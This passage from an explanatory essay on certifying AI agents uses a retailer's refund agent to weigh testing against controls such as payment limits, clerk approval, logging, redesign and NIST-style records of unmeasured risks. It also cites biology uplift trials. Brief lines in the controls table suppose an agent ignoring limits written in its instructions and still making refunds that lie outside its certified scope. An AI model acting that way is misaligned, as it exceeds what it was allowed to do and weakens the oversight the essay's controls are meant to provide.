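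Cheaper studies on computers found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions. AISI also reports that novices with a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, so the evidence is mixed. A certifier who relied only on computer tests could have overestimated what novices would achieve in the laboratory in 2025.

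For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reread the laboratory trial participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models as having requested the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 went on to use the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the failure. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with current models could easily find more uplift.

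METR (2026) puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but the trial took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out during that time. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. It proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers run before each release. A certifier could similarly test phone agents with simulated calls every quarter and with human callers once a year.

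These trials are strong evidence that tests can get done even when they are expensive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial, evidently because the harm could be so severe. The same $1.9 million would pay for about 127,000 test calls to refund agents at $15 each, but nobody has a comparable reason to buy them because a misheard refund costs so little.

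### Six alternatives to testing

The retailer has several ways to control a risk it can't test well. All of them produce some evidence, but any of them can turn into paperwork that doesn't show whether the risk is controlled.

| Control | What it can show | How it becomes empty paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on payments | The largest possible loss | The limit appears only in the agent's instructions, which it may ignore |
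| Human approval | How many bad refunds clerks reject | Clerks approve everything, and the file holds a signature for each refund |
| Narrower scope | The agent has no permission to do the risky task | The certificate excludes phone refunds, but the agent still makes them |
| Logs and monitoring | Real failures and how often they happen | Nobody reads the logs |
| Insurance exclusion | Who pays for a loss | The vendor advertises its insurance and leaves the exclusion in the small print |
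| Redesign | The risk has gone, or is now cheap to test | The old version stays switched on as a backup |

It is easy to overestimate how many of an agent's mistakes a human approver will catch. Suppose the retailer plants 20 bad refunds among the real ones a clerk reviews, and the clerk rejects 14. That is a catch rate of 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If the agent proposes a wrong refund in 1% of cases, a 70% catch rate would let wrong refunds through in 0.3% of cases, provided the clerk catches the agent's real mistakes as often as the planted ones. Butler and Finelli rejected a similar assumption about separately written programs, and it's doubtful here too, because clerks also rely on what the agent writes.

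Monitoring real calls can reveal errors caused by accents, background noise and lies that no tester thought of. If the phone line handles 1,000 refunds a month and the agent mishears 2% of them, staff who compare 149 randomly chosen recordings with the payments have at least a 95% chance of including one of the errors. Complaints are a poor substitute, since few customers complain about receiving too much. But by the time monitoring finds an error, somebody has already been paid the wrong amount. The retailer can limit the damage by allowing phone refunds of up to $20 at first and raising the limit as evidence builds up. Confidence in a new aircraft grows in a similar way, but some of the evidence about the agent would no longer apply to a new version of the model.

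The logs also have to record the right things. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers may need to treat logging as a critical function, because investigators depend on it after a failure. They give the example of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose faults were hard to prove.

An insurance exclusion is the weakest of the six because it doesn't make a wrong refund less likely, but it can still be informative. If an insurer covers refunds by text but not by phone, a buyer should ask why. The insurer may know of a problem with phone agents, or it may just have no data on them.

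Redesign is often the best option. If a programmer adds an API to the old back-office program, the agent no longer has to click on a row. The API can require both the order number and the customer's name, and refuse the refund if they don't match. Ordinary software tests can check this rule. For phone calls, the agent could text the customer and ask them to reply "yes" to receive $15. The customer then checks the amount in writing, so a misheard number matters much less. Callers without a mobile phone would need another method.

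Adding logs is a smaller redesign, and in the surname example it cut the number of runs from 2,995 to 149. An auditor should confirm that the version in use has the same logs as the version tested. A round of automated screen tests costs around $170, so a retailer would be unlikely to pay tens of thousands of dollars for an API just to avoid them, but it might do so to stop the wrong payments.

### Recording what nobody measured

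If a certifier accepts one of these controls instead of a test, the certifier should record that on the certificate. NIST already asks for this kind of record in its voluntary risk-management framework. *Measure*, part of NIST's guide to the framework, tells organizations to measure the most significant risks first and to document any risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured". It also suggests that they justify each omission and list the measures they considered but didn't use. NIST is now revising the framework, so the wording may change.

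NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Without a test, the retailer may have no idea of the likelihood, but it can often put a limit on the consequences. A certificate entry for the refund agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Customers learn which false damage claims the phone agent accepts |
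| Test result | None |
| Reason | Cannot be measured before release, because testers can't include stories that nobody has invented yet |
| Likelihood | Unknown |
| Largest loss | $2,000 a day, or $14,000 between weekly reviews |
| Controls | Limits of $200 per order and $2,000 a day; refunds go only to the card that paid; a clerk approves refunds above $100 |
| Evidence checked | The payment service refused a $201 refund and an eleventh $200 refund on the same day; the clerk rejected 14 of 20 planted refunds |
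| Not checked | Whether the clerk would recognize a new kind of false claim |
| Responsible | Head of customer service, who reviews phone refunds every week |
| Expires | After six months, or when the model, the limits or the approval rule changes |

It matters whether a vendor cannot test for a risk or chooses not to. A vendor might write that misheard amounts "cannot be measured", but measuring them with 149 simulated calls now costs about $45 in voice charges. The accurate entry would be that the vendor chose not to test, and a buyer could then ask why. An expiry date on the entry helps because a new tool can invalidate a good reason for not testing.

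Vendors could also use such entries to avoid testing awkward risks. A vendor that lists 30 untested risks in careful language may look more thorough than one that tested 20 of them and reported some failures. Buyers can guard against this by reading the loss and evidence fields first. If an entry gives no limit on the loss and no evidence for the controls, nobody has assured that risk.

### Effects that no test before release would show

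Some harm appears only after many people have started to use a technology and changed their behaviour. *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of restaurant bookings. Restaurants could take bookings by phone without charging for cancellations only because making lots of calls was a nuisance. An AI assistant can reserve tables all over town and cancel all but one. Restaurants can put up with this from one customer, but if everyone does it, they will have to charge for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone.

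The same could happen with refunds. Suppose a retailer sells 10,000 items a month and pays refunds averaging $50 to the 2% of buyers who ask, for a total of $10,000. Many other buyers notice a scratch or a late delivery but don't complain. If their AI assistants start complaining for them and the share of buyers who ask rises to 10%, the monthly total rises to $50,000. The retailer might then demand photographs and receipts for every claim, which would be hardest on honest customers who don't have an assistant. Each refund could be correct under the policy, so even a perfect test of the refund agent would find nothing wrong.

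Researchers can study some slow effects in advance. AISI lists randomized trials of emotional dependence among its methods. Such trials can show how a system affects its users, but they can't easily show what happens when nearly everyone uses it, because the comparison group would be affected too. The talk recommends simulating societies of AI agents, and these simulations should become more realistic as models improve. A simulation might show the retailer that effortless complaints will overwhelm its policy, but the prediction would depend on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones.

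Certifying a single agent is a poor way to detect such effects. A retailer whose refunds rise can't tell whether its own agent has started approving too many refunds or customers everywhere have started using AI assistants. To find out, retailers would have to pool their figures, or a regulator would have to collect them.
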